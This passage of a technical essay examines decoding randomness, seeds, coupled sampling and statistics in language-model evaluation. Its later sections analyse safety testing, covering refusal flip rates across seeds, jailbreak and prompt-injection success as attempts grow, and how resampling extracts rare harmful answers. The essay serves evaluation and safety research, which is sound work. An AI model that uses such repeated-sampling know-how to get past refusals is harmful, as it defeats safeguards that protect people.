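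In the summarising test, best-of-eight selection has an unfair advantage. A program scores eight summaries for length, required keywords, forbidden phrases and style, and keeps the best. It breaks ties with a quality score based partly on a human reference summary, which a user without the reference could not do. The researchers then use the same scores to decide whether the chosen summary succeeded. The experiment's plan included a single random summary, which would have isolated the effect of randomness, but the results table compares greedy decoding only with the best of eight.

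The reasoning test is even easier to pass, because one correct answer among 16 is enough. StrategyQA, one of its three datasets, has only yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 16 tries on all but one question in 65,536, on average. Joshi and colleagues say the model already "knows" the solution when greedy decoding gets a question wrong and some sampled answer gets it right, but one correct sample doesn't show that on a yes-or-no question.

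### Eight chances to do harm

In safety testing, it is reasonable to count any harmful answer, since a user can press "regenerate" until one appears. Joshi and colleagues used requests in the style of public jailbreak collections, some of them disguised as stories or role-play. In some prompts they told the model there was an audit, and in others that nobody would read the answer.

The paper's figures still mix the effect of sampling with the effect of asking eight times. If every prompt were equally risky, a harmful rate of 28% in eight attempts would correspond to about 4% per attempt (1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28), hardly more than the greedy rate of 3%. If instead 28% of the prompts always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did, a single random answer per prompt would already show the full 28%. The paper's curves are closer to the first case, since for many models the harmful rate is close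 to zero with one random answer and reaches 10 to 30% only with 16 or 32. So a single random answer is about as uninformative as a greedy one, and most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, which help only when sampling is random.

The paper also claims that greedy decoding misses more of the risk in stronger models. It bases this on the share of the eight-answer risk missed, which rises from 20% for Phi-2, a small model, to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. For the five safest models, though, the gap between the two risk figures stays between 25 and 27 points, and the share rises because the total risk falls. Both methods rank all seven models in the same order.

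Sampling can hide rare behaviour too. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 95% and a harmful answer with probability 5%. Temperature 0.7 lowers the 5% to about 1.5%, and top-p 0.9 then removes it, so a tester never sees the harmful answer, however many samples they draw. To estimate the risk, the tester has to use the settings that users will have, or sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off to see the model's own distribution.

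### Randomness without extra attempts

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They compared the score of one greedy run with the average score of 16 to 128 runs sampled at temperature 1 without a top-p cut-off. They scored each sampled answer separately, with no voting or selection. Greedy decoding usually scored higher, as it did for these three of their seven models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

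| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

A likely reason is that sampling at temperature 1 occasionally picks an improbable token, and one wrong token can make a program fail. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, where six of the seven models did better with sampling, mostly by a point or less. The choice also reversed the ranking of two models on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests. Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

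If randomness alone tends to lower scores, the gains in *Stochastic CHAOS* must come mainly from voting and selection. Song and colleagues saw the same effect when they allowed several attempts. When a perfect judge picked the best answer, Llama-3-8B beat GPT-4-Turbo's score on both tests in the table. When a reward model (a program trained to rate answers) picked instead, Llama-3-8B beat GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K with only eight attempts, but it scored far lower than it did with the perfect judge.

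A greedy answer can be correct by accident, as one of their examples shows. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not pay again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class he attends. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was four, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Song and colleagues count this as a success for greedy decoding, but the greedy solution works out that each class costs $6 and then subtracts those 6 dollars from the 10 classes. The sampled answers give a better idea of whether the model can solve the problem.

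Greedy decoding has since lost its advantage on at least some tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1. On three mathematics benchmarks, higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. The developers of several of these models had reported scores at temperature 0.6. Greedy decoding tests such a model at a setting where it performs worse than usual.

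### How far a score moves with the seed

Sampling has the problem that a score from one run depends on the seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of the nine models with 20 seeds and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two competitions of 30 and 40 problems. The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation. A question that a model answers correctly with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, on 30 problems. A caption in the paper describes variation of "up to 15%", which suggests that the figure is a range between runs.

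Even so, the effect is large enough that it could account for some published gains. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on the 30-problem test fell within the range of scores the original model got with different seeds. Some papers had reported only a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size, and used three for the larger MATH500.

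More runs do not remove all the uncertainty, because the questions are a sample too. For n questions and R runs, the variance of the average score is approximately

Var(p) / n + mean of p(1 − p) / (nR)

where p varies from question to question. Only the second term shrinks with more runs. Take a test of 30 questions, of which a model always solves ten, never solves ten, and solves ten half the time. The seed gives the score of one run a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and ten runs reduce this to 1.7. The choice of questions adds another 7.5 points, which no number of runs can reduce.

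*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds at temperature zero. (Even this small spread probably comes from rounding.) The paper warns against reading the spread as a confidence interval, since the choice of questions matters more. For comparing models, it instead provides intervals calculated by resampling the questions.

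Training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the same training with different seeds and tested each resulting model with greedy decoding. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points the authors expected from the choice of 1,000 questions. Anyone comparing two training methods therefore has to repeat the training, not just the test.

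Repeating runs is now fairly common, though often only a few times. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic language models, reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs per model on each benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. A test with 100 questions varied most, by 3.1 points on average. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but they are enough to show which tests are unstable.

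An error bar is useful only if readers know what it covers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist for authors to state which sources of variation each error bar covers and whether it shows the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. With 16 runs, the standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation.

### Many recorded seeds

The main reply to *Stochastic CHAOS* is that a test can be both repeatable and varied. The losses the paper attributes to determinism come from using only one seed, or none. A tester can instead choose 16 seeds, draw one answer to each question with each seed, and publish the seeds. Anyone with the same model, hardware and batch-invariant kernels can then regenerate all 16 answers to each question exactly. The answers still differ from one another, so the tester can calculate a success rate, pass@k,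 a majority vote or the rate of harmful answers.

Joshi and colleagues accept exact repeatability for debugging, auditing past behaviour and some kinds of reinforcement learning, and they recommend "fixed random seeds", among other measures. In their experiments, however, they treat greedy decoding as the form of determinism that batch-invariant kernels promote. Those kernels work equally well at temperatures above zero, as SGLang's seeded sampling shows.

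Recording seeds does not prevent a tester from choosing a flattering one. When Song and colleagues ran Yi-1.5-9B on HumanEval 128 times, the best run scored 27.5 points above the worst. Smaller differences can also mislead. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a new sampling method with ordinary majority voting on 600 school mathematics problems. At one computing budget, the new method was ahead by 3.51 points with one seed and by about 1.7 with each of the other four. Using only the first seed would have given a repeatable result but about doubled the apparent gain. Testers can guard against this by fixing the list of seeds before seeing any results and reporting every run.

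The tester also has to send the seeds with the requests, because SGLang's deterministic mode otherwise uses its default seed for all of them and the standard deviation is zero. If a provider offers no seed, the tester can draw independent answers and publish them. Others cannot regenerate the same answers, but they can check the scoring and rerun the test. If the model has not changed, their success rate should match the published one within the error bars. This gives up bitwise reproducibility but keeps distributional reproducibility, which is enough for most benchmark scores.

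The remaining objection is that sixteen answers take about 16 times as much computing as one, which can be a lot for long reasoning tasks. If the tester only wants an average score on a large benchmark, adding questions is usually a better use of the same computing, because it shrinks both terms in the formula above. Repeated answers are worth the extra computing when the test is small and cannot grow, or when the tester wants to know how the model responds to one particular prompt, as in a search for rare harmful answers.

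## Comparing two models on the same random numbers

Often a tester only wants to know which of two models is better, which requires measuring the difference between their scores. A method from simulation called common random numbers can make that measurement more precise without adding questions or answers. Statisticians who compare two designs, such as two ways of organising the queues in a bank, give both the same random customers, so a busier afternoon cannot explain why one design has longer waits.

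*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. On benchmarks, using the same random numbers for both models led to the same conclusions as using independent ones, with up to 75% fewer samples. But when a judge compares answers in pairs, using the same random numbers can change which model ranks first.

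### Why shared numbers help

Let X and Y be the scores of two models on the same question. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two scores tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. The average of n such differences has variance Var(X − Y)/n, so halving Var(X − Y) halves the number of samples needed for a given precision.

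Suppose model A answers a question correctly with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. The table compares independent answers with the strongest possible coupling, in which B is correct only when A is.

| Outcome | Independent | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 42% | 60% |
| Only A correct | 28% | 10% |
| Only B correct | 18% | 0% |
| Neither correct | 12% | 30% |

In both columns A is correct 70% of the time and B 60%, so the average difference is 10 points. With independent answers, the variance of the difference is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. With coupled answers, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, which reduces the variance to 0.45 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.09. To get a standard error of 2 points, a tester needs 1,125 independent pairs of answers or 225 coupled pairs.

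If the covariance is negative, sharing random numbers makes the estimate noisier. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves the same rule for simulated economies run twice from the same seed.

Most testers already give both models the same questions, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Sharing random numbers as well can reduce the variation from sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling usually adds more noise to the difference than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling.

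### Coupling two models token by token

Corvelo Benz and colleagues couple models through Gumbel-max sampling. At each position in the answer, both models use the same random number for the same candidate token.

Suppose one model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, with "grey" as the only alternative. If the random number for "overcast" is 0.5, the first model picks "grey" when the number for "grey" is above 0.63, and the second when it is above 0.74. They disagree only when that number falls between 0.63 and 0.74, where the first model always picks "grey" and the second "overcast". Over all possible random numbers, the two models agree 90% of the time, compared with 54% if each used its own independent random numbers.

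With more tokens, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give the exact chance of agreement. If the models' probabilities for token i are p_i and q_i, it is

P(same token) = Σ_j 1 / Σ_i max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)

where j runs over the tokens that both models can produce. This is at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences |p_i − q_i|. No coupling can exceed 1 − D. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that the best possible coupling matches at most twice as often as Gumbel-max. To reach that optimum, however, the sampler for one model has to know the other's probabilities. Gumbel-max needs only the shared numbers, so a tester can run the models separately and add a third one later.

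Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe this with a causal model in which a fixed rule computes each token from the next-token distribution and the random numbers. Replacing one language model with another changes the distribution but not the random numbers, so any change in the text is an effect of the replacement. This assumes that the random numbers do not depend on the prompt or the language model, which a tester who runs the sampler can ensure. It also assumes a particular rule for turning numbers into tokens. Other rules would produce the same distribution for each model but different pairs of answers.

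Models with different vocabularies can share random numbers for the tokens they have in common if the sampler assigns a number to every token in either vocabulary and each model ignores the tokens it lacks. Giving both models the same seed may not be enough, because a sampler that draws one number per vocabulary token uses more numbers at each step for the model with the larger vocabulary. The coupling is also weaker than between models with the same vocabulary. If one model writes "overcast" as a single token and the other as "over" and "cast", the same word depends on different random numbers, and everything after it is shifted by one position.

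### How much it saves on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The 75% saving was the best case, and means that the variance of the difference fell to a quarter. Many pairs gained little, and very different models gained nothing. Among the Qwen models, about 40% of pairs saved at least a tenth of the samples on MMLU, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval.

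On multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer, Gumbel-max coupling never makes the estimate worse. If the models pick the correct letter with probabilities p and q, the formula above implies that both are correct with probability at least 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1), which is never below pq, the value for independent answers. For models that are correct 70% and 60% of the time, the chance that both are correct is between 48% and 60%, depending on how similar their wrong answers are, so the saving is between 25% and 80%. Coupling saves almost nothing if each model almost always picks the same letter, because there is hardly any sampling noise to remove.

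These benchmarks suit the method because the models' outputs had little chance to diverge. In this test, an MMLU answer was one letter and a GSM8K answer was one number.

### When long answers diverge

If two models have a 98% chance of agreeing on each token, their first difference comes at token 50 on average, and their 300-token answers match completely only 0.2% of the time. After the first difference, the models still use the same random numbers, but they are continuing different texts, so sharing the numbers no longer makes them more likely to choose the same words.

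Sharing random numbers can still help after the models' answers diverge. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a small Qwen model with three later versions of itself, saved after 10, 50 and 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The models answered 128 open-ended prompts in up to 768 tokens, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10. With shared Gumbel numbers, the standard error of the score differences was 0.83 to 0.88 times that of independent answers, so the same precision would take 23–32% fewer samples. Few whole answers matched. The gain probably came from shared openings, since answers that start the same way tend to take the same approach.

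Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain by coupling whole answers. Their sampler draws an answer from the original model and computes the probability of the same text under the later version. If the text is at least as probable there, the sampler reuses it as the later version's answer. If it is only 80% as probable, the sampler reuses it 80% of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from the answers that are more probable under the later version than under the original. Each model's answers still follow its own distribution, and the two answers match as often as any method allows. The standard error fell to between 0.72 and 0.77 of its value under independent sampling, equivalent to using 40–49% fewer samples. However, the sampler must compute the probability of complete texts under both models and may have to discard many draws before it finds a replacement.

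Both experiments support coupling closely related models, such as successive versions during training. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) couples several decision-making programs at once and also finds that coupling saves very little when the programs rarely make the same choice.

For unrelated models, a tester can average several independent answers to each question. Wang prefers this and calls fixing the random seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. The results for related models suggest that this is too strong, but averaging works for any pair. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 problems. With separate samples of questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same questions for both lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question lowers it to between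 2 and 4.

### How coupling can change a ranking

In many evaluations, a person or another language model picks the better of two answers. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. In the table for models A and B above, A's win rate is 28% with independent answers and 10% with coupled ones, although each model's success rate is the same in both cases. A wins only when it succeeds and B fails in the same comparison, so its win rate depends on the joint distribution of the two answers.

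With two models and answers that are either good or bad, using the same random numbers does not change the winner. A's win rate minus its loss rate is 10 points in both columns, because it always equals the difference in success rates. With three models, the order can change, as in an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues with two equally common prompts. Model 1 gives a good answer to the first prompt 40% of the time and to the second 100% of the time. The rates are 48% and 90% for model 2, and 50% and 89% for model 3. The judge prefers a good answer to a bad one and otherwise declares a tie.

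With independent answers, model 1 beats model 2 on the first prompt with probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 and on the second with probability 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, or 15.4% on average. With coupled answers, model 1 never wins on the first prompt, because model 2 succeeds whenever model 1 does. It wins 10% of the time on the second, so its average is 5%. The table shows each model's win rate averaged over its two opponents.

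| Model | Good answers | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15.45% (last) | 5.25% (first) |
| 2 | 69% | 15.675% (second) | 2.25% (last) |
| 3 | 69.5% | 16.225% (first) | 3% (second) |

These probabilities are exact, so more sampling would not make the two rankings agree. The rankings differ because models 2 and 3 resemble each other. With independent answers, each beats the other about 17% of the time by chance. Coupling turns nearly all of those wins into ties, while model 1, which has different strengths, keeps about a third of its wins.

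Neither method reliably ranks the models by their share of good answers, because the average win rate gives no credit for ties. Coupled comparison ranks them correctly in this example, but not if model 1 succeeds on the second prompt 97% of the time instead of 100%. Model 1 then has 68.5% good answers, the lowest share of the three. Independent comparison correctly ranks it last, while coupled comparison still ranks it first, with a win rate of 3.75%. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models by their share of good answers in both versions of the example.

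Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested real models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, with a strong language model as the judge. Win rates differed between coupled and independent answers. Most changes in rank were between models that had been statistically tied, so the results are much less dramatic than the constructed example. Small differences in rank need caution anyway when there are many models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends comparing models question by question and correcting for the number of pairs, since some pairs will look different by chance.

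Even if ties count as half a win, the win rate can depend on how the two models' answers are paired when the judge's preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and colleagues consider two identical models that each answer rock, paper and scissors equally often. If the models answer independently, each wins as often as it loses. If their answers are coupled so that the second model always gives the answer that beats the first's, the second wins every time. The reverse coupling makes it lose every time. Gumbel-max would not create these pairs, because identical models would give identical answers, but the example shows that the average preference between two models' answers may be undefined until the tester states how the answers are drawn together.

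Medical statisticians call a similar problem Hand's paradox. A new treatment can look better when they compare patients who received it with others who did not, yet make most of the patients it affects worse off. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) constructs a case in which the odds of a better outcome with the treatment are 1.12 when comparing separate patients, but 0.85 when comparing each patient with and without it. The difference in average outcomes is the same either way, as *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) points out. Benchmark scores are averages of this kind, so coupling leaves their expected difference unchanged.

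### Which comparison matters

Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may not be genuine, because the randomness of generation can confound the comparison. For example, a model that gives good answers half the time will beat an exact copy of itself in 25% of independent comparisons. If the two copies share random numbers, they always tie, so any win shows a real difference between the models. This helps a developer who has compressed a model see which answers changed as a result.

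But "confounded" is too strong a word. A confounder has to be related to the thing being compared, and fresh random numbers don't depend on which model receives them. They add noise that averages out over many samples, so the independent win rate correctly measures how often an answer from one model beats a separate answer from the other. People who use Chatbot Arena see such separate answers, as does anyone who asks two assistants the same question. In medicine, *Who's Winning?* (2026) also defines the win probability by comparing separate individuals, partly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

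Testers of language models do not face that obstacle, because they can run two models on the same random numbers. But a patient exists independently of the trial, whereas what counts as "the same luck" for two models depends on the sampler. Suppose one model chooses between two words with equal probability and another chooses equally among those two and a third. With shared random numbers, they choose the same word two-thirds of the time under Gumbel-max sampling, but only half the time under inverse transform sampling with the words in the same order. Both rules preserve each model's distribution, so no user could tell which one a provider had chosen, yet they can give different win rates when the models share random numbers. For a ranking meant to guide users, independently sampled answers are therefore better, with ties counted as half a win.

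## Testing refusals with a handful of seeds

Safety benchmarks usually send each harmful request to a model once and count how many it refuses. A different seed might have given a different count. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how often this happens.

Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five seeds (42 to 46), which gave 70,080 answers in total. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, full compliance or "partial", which means limited help with caveats or warnings.

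Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The table shows these flip rates for the five seeds at each temperature and for all 20 answers together. The last column gives the share of answers that were refusals.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
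| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Flip rates also depend on how many answers the tester draws. If 5% of a model's answers to some request have a different label from the rest, five answers will include at least one of them 23% of the time, and 20 answers will do so 64% of the time. With a hundred seeds, all the figures in the table would probably be higher.

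A model with a low flip rate is not necessarily safe. Gemma 3 flipped least often but also refused least. Qwen 3 refused most, yet it still flipped on more than a quarter of the requests. Models complied least at temperature 1, even though their labels changed most often there. Larsen suspects that answers at that temperature are less coherent and therefore less useful to someone with a harmful request.

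### Why the labels change

Many of the flips are between a partial answer and either a full refusal or full compliance. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so on about one request in nine, a model complied fully in some answers and refused or complied only partly in others. If partial answers count as compliance, the rate falls to 17.8%.

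The judge is another source of changes. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the answers of two models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. Because most answers are refusals, two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

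The judges agreed much less about full compliance, the label that matters most. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as full compliance, Llama gave the same label to only 1,417 and called 940 refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may reflect real variation in the models, because the judges tend to disagree about borderline answers, and a model whose behaviour really varies will produce more of those.

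The least stable requests were mostly about copyright. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 125 requests were unstable, and about 100 of these asked for copyrighted text. Among the other 764 requests, only 3 to 4% were unstable. These figures are approximate because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and the category counts do not add up exactly. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. On a benchmark without copyright requests, the model would have looked much more stable.

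At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the flips there must have other causes. One is rounding, which changes with the batch size. The other is the judge, Claude, whose labels were also sampled at random because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for 154 of the requests, yet Claude gave mixed labels to nine of those. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B found mixed labels in only one case out of 643, so the judge's inconsistency varies a lot between models.

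### One harmful answer in ten

Larsen also measured how well a single answer predicts the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority of all 20 answers on 92.5% of requests. At a fixed temperature, one answer matched the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and ten if the tester mixes temperatures.

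These percentages look high partly because most requests are easy. On 68% of requests, all 20 answers had the same label, so any one of them matched the majority. On the other 32%, a single answer matched the majority about 77% of the time. The single answer is also one of the 20 used to determine the majority, which raises the agreement a little.

The majority label is also the wrong measure for a safety test. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and otherwise complies. The majority label is "refusal", and drawing more answers only makes the tester more certain of it. Ten answers will include at least one that is harmful 65% of the time, but harmful answers will almost never be the majority. With the recommended three answers, the tester sees no harmful answer 73% of the time. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a prompt with a safe greedy answer gave three harmful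 answers in 16, and a majority vote would also label that prompt safe.

In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For at least half of these 454, a user would need only about two tries on average to get a harmful answer. The other 3,050 may still be unsafe, because even with no full compliance in 20 independent answers, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

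### How many answers it takes to see a rare failure

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, as in the pass@k formula.

| Failure probability p | 5 answers miss it | 20 answers miss it | 300 answers miss it | Answers needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | almost never | 29 |
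| 1% | 95% | 82% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 74% | 2,995 |

The numbers in the last column are close to 3/p. Testing five seeds is therefore very unlikely to find a failure with a probability of 1%, though a million uses of the same prompt would produce about 10,000 such failures.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent, so repeating a seed does not increase n. A second laboratory that uses Larsen's models, software and seeds can confirm the results, but it needs different seeds to have a new chance of finding a failure.

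If testers use one seed for a whole list of requests and the software restarts the random number generator for each request, all 876 answers begin with the same random numbers. Numbers that favour "Sure" as the first word will then favour it in every answer. Each answer still has the correct probability of being harmful, averaged over seeds, but the total number of harmful answers can vary more from seed to seed than it would with independent draws. Testers can avoid this by giving each request its own recorded seed.

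The formula applies to one request, but a benchmark contains many with different failure probabilities. If a hundred requests each have a 1% probability of failure, 300 answers per request will reveal a failure in about 95 of them. If one request always fails and the other 99 never do, the average probability is still 1%, but the tester will find failures in only that one request, no matter how many answers they sample.

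Real systems fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The observed rates are lower, evidently because some targets are much harder to break than others.

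Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting the failure probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet failed then falls as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the exponential fall for a single request. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within about two percentage points on average.

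### When the number of answers changes the result

Several 2026 studies sampled far more answers than Larsen did. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 random answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

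| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

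The figures for 10,000 answers are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one once in 10,000 times on average, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The choice of judge can also change the results substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, first once each and then 100 times each. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a failure. With 100 answers per request, the three methods found failures on 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests.

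The 100% came from a method that counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, including incoherent text. One of the researchers informally checked the answers and found a real failure on about 42% of the requests. So most of the failures that the strictest method found were probably real, and asking once had missed all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings and say they kept the settings the same for the repeated requests. The 100 answers still varied, so the software evidently did not restart from that seed each time. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check how the software handles the seed.

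Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts. When each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then drew 20 to 100 answers per prompt, depending on the temperature, and found that the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores could differ by a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

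Broadwater also concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate. This is true of the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, which rises with each extra answer per prompt, but not of the share of answers that are harmful. That share has the same expected value for three answers as for a hundred, although the smaller sample gives a noisier estimate. Studies that confuse the two rates can make a model look more dangerous simply because someone tested it more.

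Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One earlier study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, but it had counted the best of 392 answers for its own method and a single answer for the rival. If a model's refusal of a request fails 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that it fails at least once in 392 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new attack should at least do better than repeating the plain request the same number of times.

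Their own experiment, which drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings, also helps explain the effect of temperature. About 20% of individual answers were harmful at almost every setting except the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made a harmful answer less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above it. A request whose chance of a harmful answer falls from 60% to 50% still almost always produces at least one in 49 answers, while a request whose chance rises from zero to 2% now does so 63% of the time.

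Single answers are also a poor basis for comparing models request by request. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) used five seeded answers per prompt to estimate the sampling noise, and found that about 85% of the disagreement between models' single greedy answers was no more than this noise would produce.

Developers differ in how much they publish about repeated attacks. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. For prompt injection, Anthropic reported attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and OpenAI gave a single score. Google and Meta did not show how the rate grows with more attempts.

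### Forecasting failures that are too rare to sample

To see a failure with a probability of one in a million, a tester would need about three million answers to a single request. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration afterwards. If x₁ to x_k are the answers, the estimate of the failure probability is

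(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that text under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. For example, a harmful text that the altered model writes 10% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time counts as one thousandth of a failure.

With this method, 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, it matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

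A developer also has to worry about untested requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of many future requests will be. They measure the failure probability p of each request in a small test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the worst request's score, −ln(−ln p), should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

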